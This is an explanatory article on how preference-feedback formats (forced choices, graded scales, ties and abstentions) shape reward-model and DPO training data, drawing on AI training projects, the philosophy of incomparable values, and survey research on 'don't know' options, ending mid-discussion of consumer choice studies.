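# Forced choices, graded scales, ties and abstentions in the feedback used to train AI

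## The four response formats and how answers become rewards

Preference feedback records what a judge thought of an AI system's outputs, usually which one the judge thought was better. Developers use it to train language models, and both developers and outside evaluators use it to rank finished models. The judge may be a person, such as a paid annotator or a chatbot user, or another language model instructed how to judge. Preference feedback matters most where no program can check an answer. Software can test whether code runs, for example, but not whether an explanation is clear.

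A judge has to answer in some format, meaning a fixed set of options. To show what the format does, this section uses the same two responses for every format and changes only the options. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is "Three to four days in a sealed container, if you chill it within two hours of cooking." Answer B is "Up to four days. Cool it soon after cooking and keep it covered." Both give sound advice at about the same length. A puts a time limit on the cooling and B is a little quicker to read, so a careful judge could well decide that neither is better.

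| Format | Question to the judge | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which answer is better? | A; B |
| Graded, as a single-response score | How good is this answer? (one answer at a time) | 1; 2; 3; 4; 5 |
| Graded, as a graded comparison | Which answer is better, and by how much? | A much better; A better; A slightly better; B slightly better; B better; B much better |
| Ties allowed | Which answer is better? | A; B; about equally good |
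| Abstention allowed | Which answer is better? | A; B; can't tell |

In a forced choice, the judge has to name a winner. A judge who sees no difference between the rice answers and picks A leaves the same record as one who strongly prefers A.

Graded feedback covers two different tasks. In single-response scoring, the judge scores one answer without comparing it to anything, and a developer can later form a pair by comparing two scores. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of ratings by the language model GPT-4, was turned into training pairs this way. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers matched the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. If both rice answers score 4, they tie, although no judge has called them equal. In a graded comparison, the judge sees both answers and reports which is better and by how much. The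 six-point version in the table has no midpoint, so the judge must still favor one answer. Adding a midpoint would make it a graded format that allows ties, so the formats can overlap.

A tie and an abstention both leave the developer without a winner, but a tie is a judgment about the answers, while an abstention gives information about the judge, such as a lack of knowledge about food safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, with separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". In one task, the robot had to keep a pendulum upright. The instructions warned of many ties, where the pendulum had fallen over, and many "can't tells", where it was off the side of the screen. If "can't tell" is the only alternative to choosing a winner, a judge who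 is sure that two responses are equal must either misuse the button or choose a winner anyway.

### From a label to a reward

To train on these answers, developers need to turn them into numbers. Most start from a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

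P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of two answers to the same prompt, and the difference r_A − r_B is the reward margin. The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. A margin of 2 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, so a judge should pick A 88 times in 100. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, and a margin of 0.1, which might suit the rice answers, gives about 0.52.

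The equation makes the chance that A wins and the chance that B wins add up to one, so it doesn't allow for ties. Its predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. A judge who finds both answers dreadful cannot show this by comparing them.

The rewards come from a reward model, which is a language model that developers have altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and a response. They train it on the recorded judgments by lowering this loss, averaged over the dataset:

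loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

Here r_c and r_r are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and the logarithm is natural. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected response 2 higher, the loss is 2.13. The loss keeps shrinking as the chosen response's margin grows, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore treats one recorded win for rice answer A the same way as a recorded win for a correct answer over a dangerous one. Both labels push the margin wider, and the strength of the push depends on what the reward model already predicts, not on how strongly the judge felt.

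Forced choices can still show that two responses are close if there are enough judgments, on this pair or on similar ones, and if judges who see no difference choose more or less at random. For example, if 100 judges compare the rice answers and split 52 to 48, the loss over all 100 labels is lowest at a margin of log(52/48), about 0.08, which fits two nearly equal answers well. But if judges who see no difference lean towards the longer answer, or towards whichever comes first, the reward model learns to treat that preference as a sign of quality.

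Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the policy, the language model that users will actually talk to, to produce responses with high rewards, often by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave the separate reward model out. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the usual training goal, which is high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model (normally the policy as it was before this stage). The best policy under that goal has a known form: it gives each response its old probability times e^(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward r gives β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both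 responses and drops out of the margin. The policy's own probabilities can then take the place of the rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the winning response, and y_l is the losing one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it.

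Meta set β to 0.1 for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At that value, a margin of 2 means that the winner's probability relative to the loser's has grown by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. Small changes per token can produce a factor this large because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or pieces of words). Responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens, and at that length, making each token of the winner 7% more likely would be enough.

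DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't account for how close the judge found the two responses. Its loss, like the reward model's, takes only a winner and a loser. At the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss gives every pair the same weight, whether or not the judge hesitated. A developer who lets judges record more than which response won must either adapt the loss or discard the extra information.

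### What well-known projects asked, and what they kept

Christiano and colleagues adapted the loss so that a clear choice put the label's whole weight on one clip. A tie put half on each, which made the loss lowest when the two rewards were equal. The team left "can't tell" answers out of the dataset and told contractors on the Atari games to avoid that answer unless they were truly confused. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the difference is obvious.

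In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web. Their judges marked which claims had support, rated several qualities separately and then gave a verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". Each comparison took about ten minutes. Training used only the final verdict, merged "much better" with "better", and counted a tie as half a win for each answer. The team also tried using some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Judges could flag a question that made no sense or that nobody should answer, and skip the rest of the comparison. Towards the end, the team removed the flags because it felt that judges were overusing them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the judges were shirking or the questions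 were bad, and the same doubt arises in any project that lets judges skip questions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the early assistant models of the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chose between two responses and showed how strong their preference was, on a scale that Lambert says had eight points. Such a scale has no midpoint, so every answer favors one response. The team first dropped every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference, then treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. The two middle positions therefore worked much like a tie option whose answers are discarded.

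Llama 3's annotators picked one of two responses and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained on pairs from the top two levels and discarded the rest as too similar. It also stopped adjusting the loss for the strength of each preference, because the adjustment helped less as the data grew.

In the chip maker Nvidia's recent sets of human preference data, some of the largest released, ties can arise from averaging annotators' votes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons for the latest set, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with three to five annotators judging each. Annotators could choose any of the six points of the graded comparison in the table above or "Neither response is valid", but could not declare a tie. The team kept the three annotations that agreed best, averaged them and rounded to the nearest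 whole number. Two votes for "A slightly better" and one for "B slightly better" average to a third of a point in A's favour, which rounds to zero, so a two-to-one majority becomes a tie. Wang and colleagues published these pairs but did not train their reward models on them. In the preceding dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), pairs that came out at zero made up 22% of the samples, and the team excluded them as low-confidence preferences that might add noise. A single vote for "Neither response is valid" removed a pair from HelpSteer3-Preference, which makes sense because the Bradley–Terry model cannot use the information that both answers are bad.

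Most training in 2025 and 2026 still used the binary label. In the edition of his book dated 29 November 2026, Lambert calls it "the most common practice" to reduce graded answers to a chosen and a rejected response, and he writes in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that almost everyone does so. Discarding ties is also common, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out, although statisticians have had versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties (the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models) for half a century. The evidence for this is limited, because Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have published all their human preference data along with their collection methods, and closed laboratories reveal even less.

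Ties are more likely to count in rankings of finished models than in training. Voters can call a tie on Arena, a public site where people compare two chatbots side by side. The model judge in MT-Bench, a widely copied test of chat ability, can also call a tie instead of choosing A or B. The same rice answers might therefore count as equal in a ranking, but in training they might count as a win for A or not count at all.

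All this makes it hard to read a preference dataset as a plain description of the responses in it. In the general, science and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, the labels cluster at "better" in one direction or the other, while in the multilingual part they cluster around zero. The options were the same throughout, but a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and those prompts came from an older and perhaps easier collection. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to commit themselves, or that easier prompts may have drawn more similar responses from the models. Their data cannot separate the two explanations. Between projects, the options differ too, so if one dataset has many clear winners and another has many near-ties, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the responses and how much from the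 options the judges were given.

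## What a forced choice records and what it hides

A judge who has to choose between the two rice answers may have no preference to report. There are at least five possible reasons.

| Why the judge has no preference | In the rice example | What could produce a preference |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equal | Each is exactly as good as the other | Nothing, if the judge is accurate |
| The difference is too small to detect | B is slightly clearer, but the judge doesn't notice | Closer reading, or more judges |
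| Their merits cannot be weighed against each other | A is more precise and B is quicker to read, and no exchange rate between the two seems right | Perhaps nothing |
| The criterion is ambiguous | "Better" could mean safer or easier to follow | Clearer instructions |
| The judge lacks knowledge | The judge doesn't know whether the two-hour limit is correct | Looking it up |

A forced choice records all five as a win for A or a win for B. The judge would not have stated these manufactured preferences if a tie or an abstention had been available. A tie option suits equality, and a "can't tell" button suits missing knowledge, but neither obviously fits the other three. The reasons also call for different remedies. For example, a developer who hires more judges to settle an ambiguous criterion will mostly learn how many people read the question one way.

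In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on incommensurable values, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the "covering value" of the comparison. Philosophy may be better than the children's game of pushpin as a way to gain understanding but worse as a way to relax. When judges are asked "Which answer is better?", each has to supply a covering value.

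Naming a covering value doesn't always solve the problem, because most covering values have parts. Philosophical talent, in Chang's example, includes originality and clarity, and two reasonable ways of weighting them can rank the same pair of philosophers differently. A chatbot's helpfulness also has parts that can be weighted in different ways. A developer can fix the weights in the instructions, which resolves the ambiguity and much of the difficulty of weighing, but the labels then reflect the developer's weights as well as the judges' opinions.

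### The small-improvement test

Philosophers test whether two options are equal, or have merits that cannot be weighed against each other, by slightly improving one of them. In an example Chang adapts from Joseph Raz (1986), someone judges that a particular career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than a particular career as a lawyer. Raising the clarinettist's salary by ten dollars makes the music career better than it was, but it seems reasonable to deny that it is now better than the legal career. If the two careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one should have made it better than the other, so they were not equal.

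The entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Incommensurable Values*, gives the general form. A+ is a slightly improved version of A, and all the comparisons use the same covering value:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

A developer could try this on the rice answers by adding a useful reminder about reheating to A. A judge who had called A and B equal, and who agrees that the reminder improves A, should now prefer the improved A to B. If the judge still has no preference, they probably had some reason other than equality for not choosing.

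Messerli and Reuter (2017), in *Hard Cases of Comparison*, ran the test on people they recruited online. One group compared careers at two similar law firms. Of those who called the firms neither better nor worse, only 9.8% still said so when one firm offered two extra days of holiday. Another group compared a career as a lawyer with a career as an artist. Of the 42 who called these neither better nor worse, 33 (78.6%) still said so after the lawyer got the extra holiday. Twenty of those 33 also said that the legal career was better with the extra holiday than without it. The other 13 did not, perhaps because two days seemed too little to matter or because they had stopped paying attention. The full pattern therefore appeared in 20 of the 42.

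Differences too small to detect can produce the same pattern. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) pointed out that people cannot perceive every difference in value, so a person can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but not between A and C. His example was a row of 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a sugar cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbors, but someone may prefer the first cup, with one cube, to the last, with five.

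Suppose a judge notices only differences larger than 0.6 on a quality scale, and that A is worth 5.0, B 5.4 and A+ 5.7. The judge sees no difference between A and B (0.4), prefers A+ to A (0.7) and sees no difference between A+ and B (0.3). The judge's impressions match all three premises, yet the responses have a definite order, with A+ best and A worst.

A larger improvement to A would reveal the imitation. If the judge cannot tell A from B, the two are within 0.6 of each other, so raising A by more than 1.2 must make it noticeably better than B. But this assumes the same threshold for every pair, which seems doubtful. A judge can easily spot one corrected error between two otherwise identical texts but easily miss it when the other text is organized differently. Such a judge could produce the pattern even when A and B are exactly equal in quality.

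Messerli and Reuter consider whether their participants found law and art too close in value to tell which they preferred. They think it implausible that most people would still be unable to tell after one option was improved by two days of holiday. The law firm comparison supports them, since two days was clearly enough to notice there, but it may not be enough when someone is trying to imagine two different lives. In a further experiment, people who had called law and architecture neither better nor worse wanted about nine extra days, on average, before they would choose one over the other. Someone with only a vague sense of what each career is worth might well answer that way.

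Philosophers also disagree about what the test proves when it works. Donald Regan, whose objection Chang discusses, held that people in these cases are entitled to say only that they don't know which option is better. Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee that has read everything by two philosophers, consulted experts, deliberated at length and concluded that neither is more talented. The committee has positive evidence that neither is better. Annotators who spend a few minutes on a comparison usually have much less evidence, so Regan's objection is more serious for preference data than for Chang's committee.

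Chang denies that the options are incomparable and thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers think words like "better" are vague, so it is indeterminate which of the usual three relations holds. For collecting feedback, whether Regan is right matters more than which of these two views is right, because only his view implies that there is a definite answer that more information might reveal.

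Whatever causes the pattern, a standard reward model cannot represent it. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B, choose A+ over A 95% of the time, and still split evenly between A+ and B. The Bradley–Terry model can fit the first two results only by giving A and B equal rewards and placing A+ 2.94 above A. It then predicts that A+ beats B 95% of the time, although the judges split evenly between them.

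### Why more forced choices don't help

If individual judges can't reliably sort these cases out, collecting more forced choices won't solve the problem. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that forced choices alone can't separate the cases, however many a developer collects.

Their model covers one comparison and a large pool of judges. Each time a judge considers the comparison, the judge has an underlying answer: +1 if A is better, −1 if B is better, and 0 for anything else, including a tie, a refusal or merits that the judge cannot weigh. The same judge may have different answers on different occasions. For each judge, let a be the chance of a 0, and let m be the chance of a +1 minus the chance of a −1. Three numbers then describe the pool:

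- **μ (mu)** is the average of m over all judges. It gives the overall direction, from −1 (everyone always prefers B) to 1 (everyone always prefers A).
- **τ (tau)** is the variance of m between judges. It measures lasting disagreement, and it is zero if all judges lean the same way to the same degree.
- **α (alpha)** is the average of a, or the share of underlying answers that are 0.

In a forced choice, a judge whose underlying answer is 0 flips a fair coin. The labels are anonymous, so the developer cannot see whether two of them came from the same judge. The proof that such labels fix only μ is short:

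1. A judge's chances of +1, 0 and −1 add up to 1, so the chance of a +1 is (1 − a + m)/2.
2. The judge picks A after a +1, or after a 0 if the coin favors A. The total chance is (1 − a + m)/2 + a/2 = (1 + m)/2, and a has canceled out.
3. Averaged over the pool, the chance that a label favors A is (1 + μ)/2.
4. A label has only two possible values, so this one probability describes its distribution completely. Two pools with the same μ produce labels with the same statistics, and no analysis of those labels can tell the pools apart.

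This would do little harm if μ determined τ and α, but it only limits them. A judge who answers 0 on 60% of occasions can lean towards A or B on only the other 40%, so |m| is at most 1 − a. Taking averages gives the first limit, α ≤ 1 − |μ|. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, and so at most 1 − a. The average of m² is μ² + τ, which gives the second limit, τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Saravanan and colleagues also show that every combination within these limits is possible. If all judges share the same probabilities for the three answers, τ is zero. If each judge always repeats one answer (+1 for some, 0 for others and −1 for the rest), τ reaches its maximum. Mixing the two kinds of pool gives every value in between.

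A 50/50 split, for example, means that μ is 0. Each judge's preference may change at random from one occasion to the next (τ = 0, α = 0). Half the judges may always prefer A and half always prefer B (τ = 1, α = 0). Or nobody may have any preference (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, and perhaps give different users different responses in the second. In the third, it makes sense to ask a better question or leave the pair alone. Any rule that uses only forced choices and correctly identifies one of these pools 90% of the time will also mistake each of the others for it 90% of the time.

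### An example with 70% choosing A

If 70% of the labels favor A, then (1 + μ)/2 = 0.7, so μ is 0.4. The share of non-choices, α, could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything up to 1 − α − 0.16.

Two different pools of judges could produce a 70/30 split in favor of A. In the first, 40% of the judges always prefer A, and the other 60% have no preference and flip coins. The coin flips give A another 30% of the labels, for 70% in total. Of every 100 labels, 60 are manufactured preferences, including all 30 that favor B. In the second pool, 40% again always prefer A, but the other 60% feel a momentary preference each time, which is as likely to favor B as A. This pool has no manufactured preferences, but a reward model would learn the same margin from both, log(70/30), or about 0.85.

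Checking how often judges agree doesn't help. In any pool where the average chance of picking A is μ = 0.7, two different judges disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

Asking the same judge twice does add information. A judge who picks A with probability (1 + m)/2 gives two different answers with probability 2 × (1 + m)/2 × (1 − m)/2, or (1 − m²)/2. The average of this probability over the pool is (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Two different judges disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, which is higher by τ/2. If two different judges disagree 42% of the time and judges contradict themselves 30% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24.

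That still leaves α unknown. In both of the pools above, 40% of the judges never contradict themselves and 60% do so half the time, for an overall rate of 30%. With τ at 0.24, α can still be anything from 0 to 0.6, so the repeats don't narrow it at all in this example.

An abstention option distinguishes the two pools if judges use it for every underlying 0. In the pool with the coin-flippers, 40% choose A and 60% decline. In the pool with fleeting preferences, 70% choose A, 30% choose B and nobody declines. The share who decline is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ.

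Finding τ still requires asking each judge more than once. If 40% of judges choose A and 60% decline, they may be two fixed groups, as above, with τ at 0.24. But every judge might instead choose A 40% of the time and decline otherwise, which would make τ zero.

### Do real judges fit the model?

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. In the main simulation, they created 360 comparisons of three types, which called respectively for averaging out noise, personalizing and asking further questions. With 512 forced choices per comparison, a rule for picking the right action did little better than chance. Adding either repeats or abstentions helped with some types, but only the two together reliably identified all three. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but it cannot show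 that they hold for real judges. The team also trained no reward model on the data.

The simulation also used more labels per comparison than datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference, where three to five annotators per comparison are far too few to estimate τ or α for each one. A developer could still estimate the average τ and α across a dataset, because the gap between the two disagreement rates, averaged over many comparisons, is half the average τ.

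The fair coin is probably the least realistic of the assumptions. Saravanan and colleagues chose it as the most favorable case for forced choices, and they show that with a biased coin the labels no longer determine even μ. Suppose 30% of judges firmly prefer B, and the other 70% have no preference but all pick A because it is longer. Then 70% of the labels favor A although nobody prefers it. If the bias is unknown, a 70% share for A is compatible with any μ from −0.3 to 0.7. Randomizing the order of the responses corrects for a habit of picking whichever comes first, since each response then comes first half the time, but it doesn't correct for a habit of picking the longer one.

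Judges who notice no difference between two responses may still pick the better one slightly more than half the time. A forced choice records this faint evidence, which a tie or an abstention would discard, and with enough labels the evidence adds up. I think this is the best reason to force choices when differences are small. It depends on quality influencing these picks more than length or position does, which a developer cannot check from the forced choices alone.

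The formula for τ assumes that a judge's two answers are independent apart from the judge's stable leanings, but people may remember their first answer. Suppose nobody in a pool has a preference, and each judge answers at random the first time, then remembers that answer and repeats it. Judges never contradict themselves, while different judges disagree half the time, so the formula gives a τ of 1, as if the pool were completely divided. Habits have a similar effect, for instance if some judges break ties in favor of longer answers and others in favor of shorter ones. Leaving more time between the repeats might reduce the effect of memory, but not of habit. Independence is easier to arrange with a language model judge, which has no memory of an earlier answer if the developer asks again in a fresh conversation, although a model set to give its most likely answer every time will repeat itself.

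Putting every non-choice into one category is convenient for the proof, but it merges states that call for different remedies. In an extension, Saravanan and colleagues split the 0 into ties and incomparable responses, and show that offering a separate option for each reveals the share of each. This works only if judges know which state they are in. A judge who sees no difference between two responses cannot tell by introspection whether they are equal or differ by less than the judge can detect.

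Finally, the model assumes that adding an option to abstain reveals judges' underlying answers without changing them. Judges might use the option to save effort, as the WebGPT team suspected of its judges, or give non-attitudes (answers with no opinion behind them) even when they could decline.

A developer can partly check whether judges who would abstain split evenly when forced to choose by randomly assigning judges to a forced choice or to the same question with an abstention option. If they do split evenly, A's share in the forced choice should equal its share with the option available plus half the share who decline. For example, if 40% choose A and 60% decline, A should get 70% in the forced choice. If A gets 80% instead, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, then either the judges who would abstain favor A when forced to choose, or the option changed the judges' answers.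 A match would be reassuring, though the two errors could cancel out.

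## How people answer when opting out is allowed or barred

For decades, survey researchers have run experiments that offer a "don't know" option to one random group of people and not to another. Most of the questions concern politics, so the results may not carry over to annotators comparing chatbot responses. But the results have contributed to a dispute over whether people who choose "don't know" have an opinion to give, and AI developers face the same question.

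### Do people who say "don't know" have an opinion?

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Their answers matched about as well over four years as over two, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made them match less well over the longer period. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. On this view, a "don't know" option filters out random answers and leaves the real ones. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can make people with real opinions look just as changeable.

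Questions about made-up topics show most clearly that surveys can produce opinions people don't really hold. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist. About a third took a side when the interviewer didn't offer "don't know", but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

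For *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance* (1980), Schuman and Presser asked people about real but obscure bills. About 30% gave an opinion when "don't know" wasn't offered as an option, compared with about 10% when it was. People seemed to guess what a bill would do from a name like "Monetary Control Bill", often wrongly, and then gave a sensible answer about the bill they had imagined. An annotator who knows nothing about food safety could judge the rice answers in the same way, by assuming that whoever mentions a two-hour limit must know the subject.

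The psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a rival account in 1991. To answer a question properly, people have to work out what it means, search their memories and combine what they find into a judgment. Some people put in less effort, which is called satisficing, and answering "don't know" takes about the least effort of all. On this account, offering "don't know" loses real opinions that people would have reported if pressed a little more.

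Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested the two accounts in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990. The least educated people chose "no opinion" most often. Both accounts predict this, since these people might have fewer opinions on public affairs or find the questions harder. Other patterns favor satisficing. People chose "no opinion" more often late in the interview, though fatigue shouldn't remove an opinion. They also chose it more often if they had put little effort into the interview or if they answered in secret instead of aloud.

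Krosnick and colleagues then checked the quality of the answers. If people who would have chosen "don't know" answer at random when they lack that option, the group without it should give less consistent answers from one interview to the next. Its answers should also change less when researchers change the question in a way that ought to matter. The team found neither problem and concluded that offering the option may lose some meaningful opinions without improving quality.

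The consistency test could easily miss a modest number of people who answer at random, though. Suppose 85% of people hold opinions that they repeat 80% of the time, and the other 15% pick randomly between two options. Overall consistency would be 75.5% instead of 80%, a drop that only a fairly large sample could reliably detect. People who repeat the same uninformed guess wouldn't lower consistency at all.

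### The question reopened online

Many survey organizations leave out "don't know" because of this research. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, checked whether the advice to leave it out still holds for online panels. They recruited 4,810 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them whether they supported or opposed policies on eight issues. A random half also saw a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip any question.

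The group without a "don't know" option left only 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered, while the group with one declined to give an opinion 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. The rate was 38.5% on the federal estate tax, 20% on capital gains tax and about 6% to 13% on the rest. People who had first seen the estate tax question with a "don't know" option were later asked it again without one. One of them wrote to complain: "I had no idea at all what to answer on that one".

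People who gave an opinion when they could have said "don't know" were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered that option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. One would expect this difference if unsure people chose "don't know", so it doesn't show that the option made anybody think harder.

Among those who took a side, the option shifted support away from an even split by an average of only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The shift was statistically significant on just one of the eight issues, Covid vaccine mandates, where it was three points. One such result in eight tests isn't very surprising.

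The published averages also allow a rough check on whether people who would decline to answer choose at random when they can't. The more popular side of an issue got 67.3% of responses when people had to choose and 58.8% when they could decline, which 15% did. If those 15% had split evenly when forced to choose, the popular side would have got 66.3%. The actual 67.3% implies that about 57% of them chose the popular side, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out random choice.

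The effects were larger among people who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. Without a "don't know" option, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax, a shift of ten points. Their answers also shifted away from an even split by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill, while well-informed people's answers hardly changed on these issues. These shifts look like the result of random answering when "don't know" wasn't offered. However, three of the eight issues didn't show this pattern even among the least informed, and Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that people may have satisficed or relied on rules of thumb on those issues.

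The two studies mostly agree on the overall balance of opinion. They disagree on whether a developer or pollster can safely leave out the "don't know" option, and the survey mode may explain much of the disagreement. People in an interview can say "don't know" even if nobody offers it, but on a web form they can only skip the question, and hardly anyone does. Krosnick and colleagues therefore compared offering the option with leaving people to volunteer it. The online experiment, whose web form resembles most annotation interfaces, came close to comparing the option with a forced choice.

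The topics and respondents differed too. The largest effect in 2024 appeared on the topic of a tax that few people understand, among the least informed fifth of a paid online panel. Krosnick and colleagues measured answer quality across whole household samples, where a problem limited to some people on some topics would be hard to see. For annotation, this suggests that leaving out "can't tell" harms answers most when non-specialists are given specialist questions, and may have little effect on questions that everyone understands.

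Neither account covers people who have an opinion but would rather not share it. Berinsky (2004), whose work Elkjær and Wlezien discuss, found that some people answered "don't know" to avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on racial integration. Annotators asked to judge a response about race or religion might abstain for the same reason, and the remaining labels would then lean towards socially acceptable views.

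### What a middle option adds

A midpoint such as "neither agree nor disagree" is meant for people whose opinion lies in the middle. Schuman and Presser found that offering one usually raised the share of middle answers by 10 to 20 percentage points without much changing the ratio between the two sides. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked people who had chosen a midpoint what they meant by it, and found that the great majority had no opinion. They called these answers "face-saving don't knows" because a midpoint lets people avoid admitting ignorance. Counting these answers as "don't know" changed the survey's results.

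The same two people can therefore leave quite different records, depending on what a form offers besides the two sides:

| Extra options | Someone who finds the sides equal | Someone with no idea |
|---|---|---|
| None | Picks a side | Picks a side |
| Midpoint only | Chooses the midpoint | Picks a side, or chooses the midpoint |
| "Don't know" only | Picks a side, or misuses "don't know" | Says "don't know", or picks a side |
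| Both | Chooses the midpoint | Says "don't know", or chooses the midpoint to save face |

A tie button in an annotation interface has the same problem. An annotator who can't judge food safety may well call the rice answers equally good, since that sounds like a finding rather than a failure to reach one. Offering "can't tell" alongside the tie helps, but only if annotators don't mind using it. A developer could also copy Sturgis and colleagues and ask a sample of annotators what their ties meant.

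Some projects' instructions combine ties and abstentions in one option. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models across languages and cultures, let annotators choose response 1, response 2 or "both are equal". It told them to use "both are equal" only if necessary, when they could not analyze the responses or when both were garbage. If both were good, they had to pick the better one, so annotators would rarely use "both are equal" for two equally good responses if they followed these rules. They also had to explain each decision in a 20-to-35-second voice recording.

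The human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separated "Tie", for two equally good responses, from "Both bad / cannot judge", and told annotators that they didn't have to force a preference. The latter option still combines annotators who are sure that both responses are bad with those who can't judge. Tie rates from these two projects would not be comparable, even for the same pairs of responses.

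### How an opt-out changes which option wins

Consumer research gives more reason to doubt that people without a preference choose at random with equal odds when they have to choose. If those who decline had been made to choose, they would not have split evenly among the options, or in the same proportions as the people who did choose.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, asked 190 students to imagine shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. Some saw one attractive product, and others saw it next to an equally attractive rival or a clearly worse one. All could put off the purchase. For the speakers, 62% bought when there was only one product, about half when there was an equally attractive rival, and 69% when the second product was worse. Averaged over the four kinds of product, an equally attractive rival raised the share who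 put off buying by 11 points, and a worse one lowered it by 14. The results were similar when 300 other students saw all the products in advance, which makes it less likely that the second product had its effect by changing students' ideas about what else was for sale.

Students put off buying about as often when the two good products differed in two features as when they differed in four. They seem to have delayed mainly because neither product stood out as better, not because they had more to compare. When Dhar had 30 students think aloud, those who put off choosing between two good products made an average of 2.6 favorable remarks about one and 2.4 about the other. Those who chose averaged 2.6 about the product they picked and 1.4 about the other.

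In another of his experiments, some students first rated how much each feature made them want each product. This made the products seem closer in appeal, and the share of students who put off choosing rose by 17 percentage points. Annotation projects often use a similar procedure. WebGPT's judges rated several qualities separately before giving a verdict, which may have produced more ties than just asking which answer was better.

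An annotator who calls two responses equal may think both are good or both are bad. Declining two products, by contrast, can mean that a shopper finds neither good enough, because the shopper keeps the money and may find something better later.

The strongest evidence that opting out affects some options more than others comes from Dhar and Simonson's *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003). They studied two well-known ways a third option affects the choice between two others. In the compromise effect, which Simonson had predicted and found in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), a product gains share when it becomes the middle option, such as the mid-priced camera of three. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy, which few people choose because it is inferior, increases the share of whichever option it most resembles.

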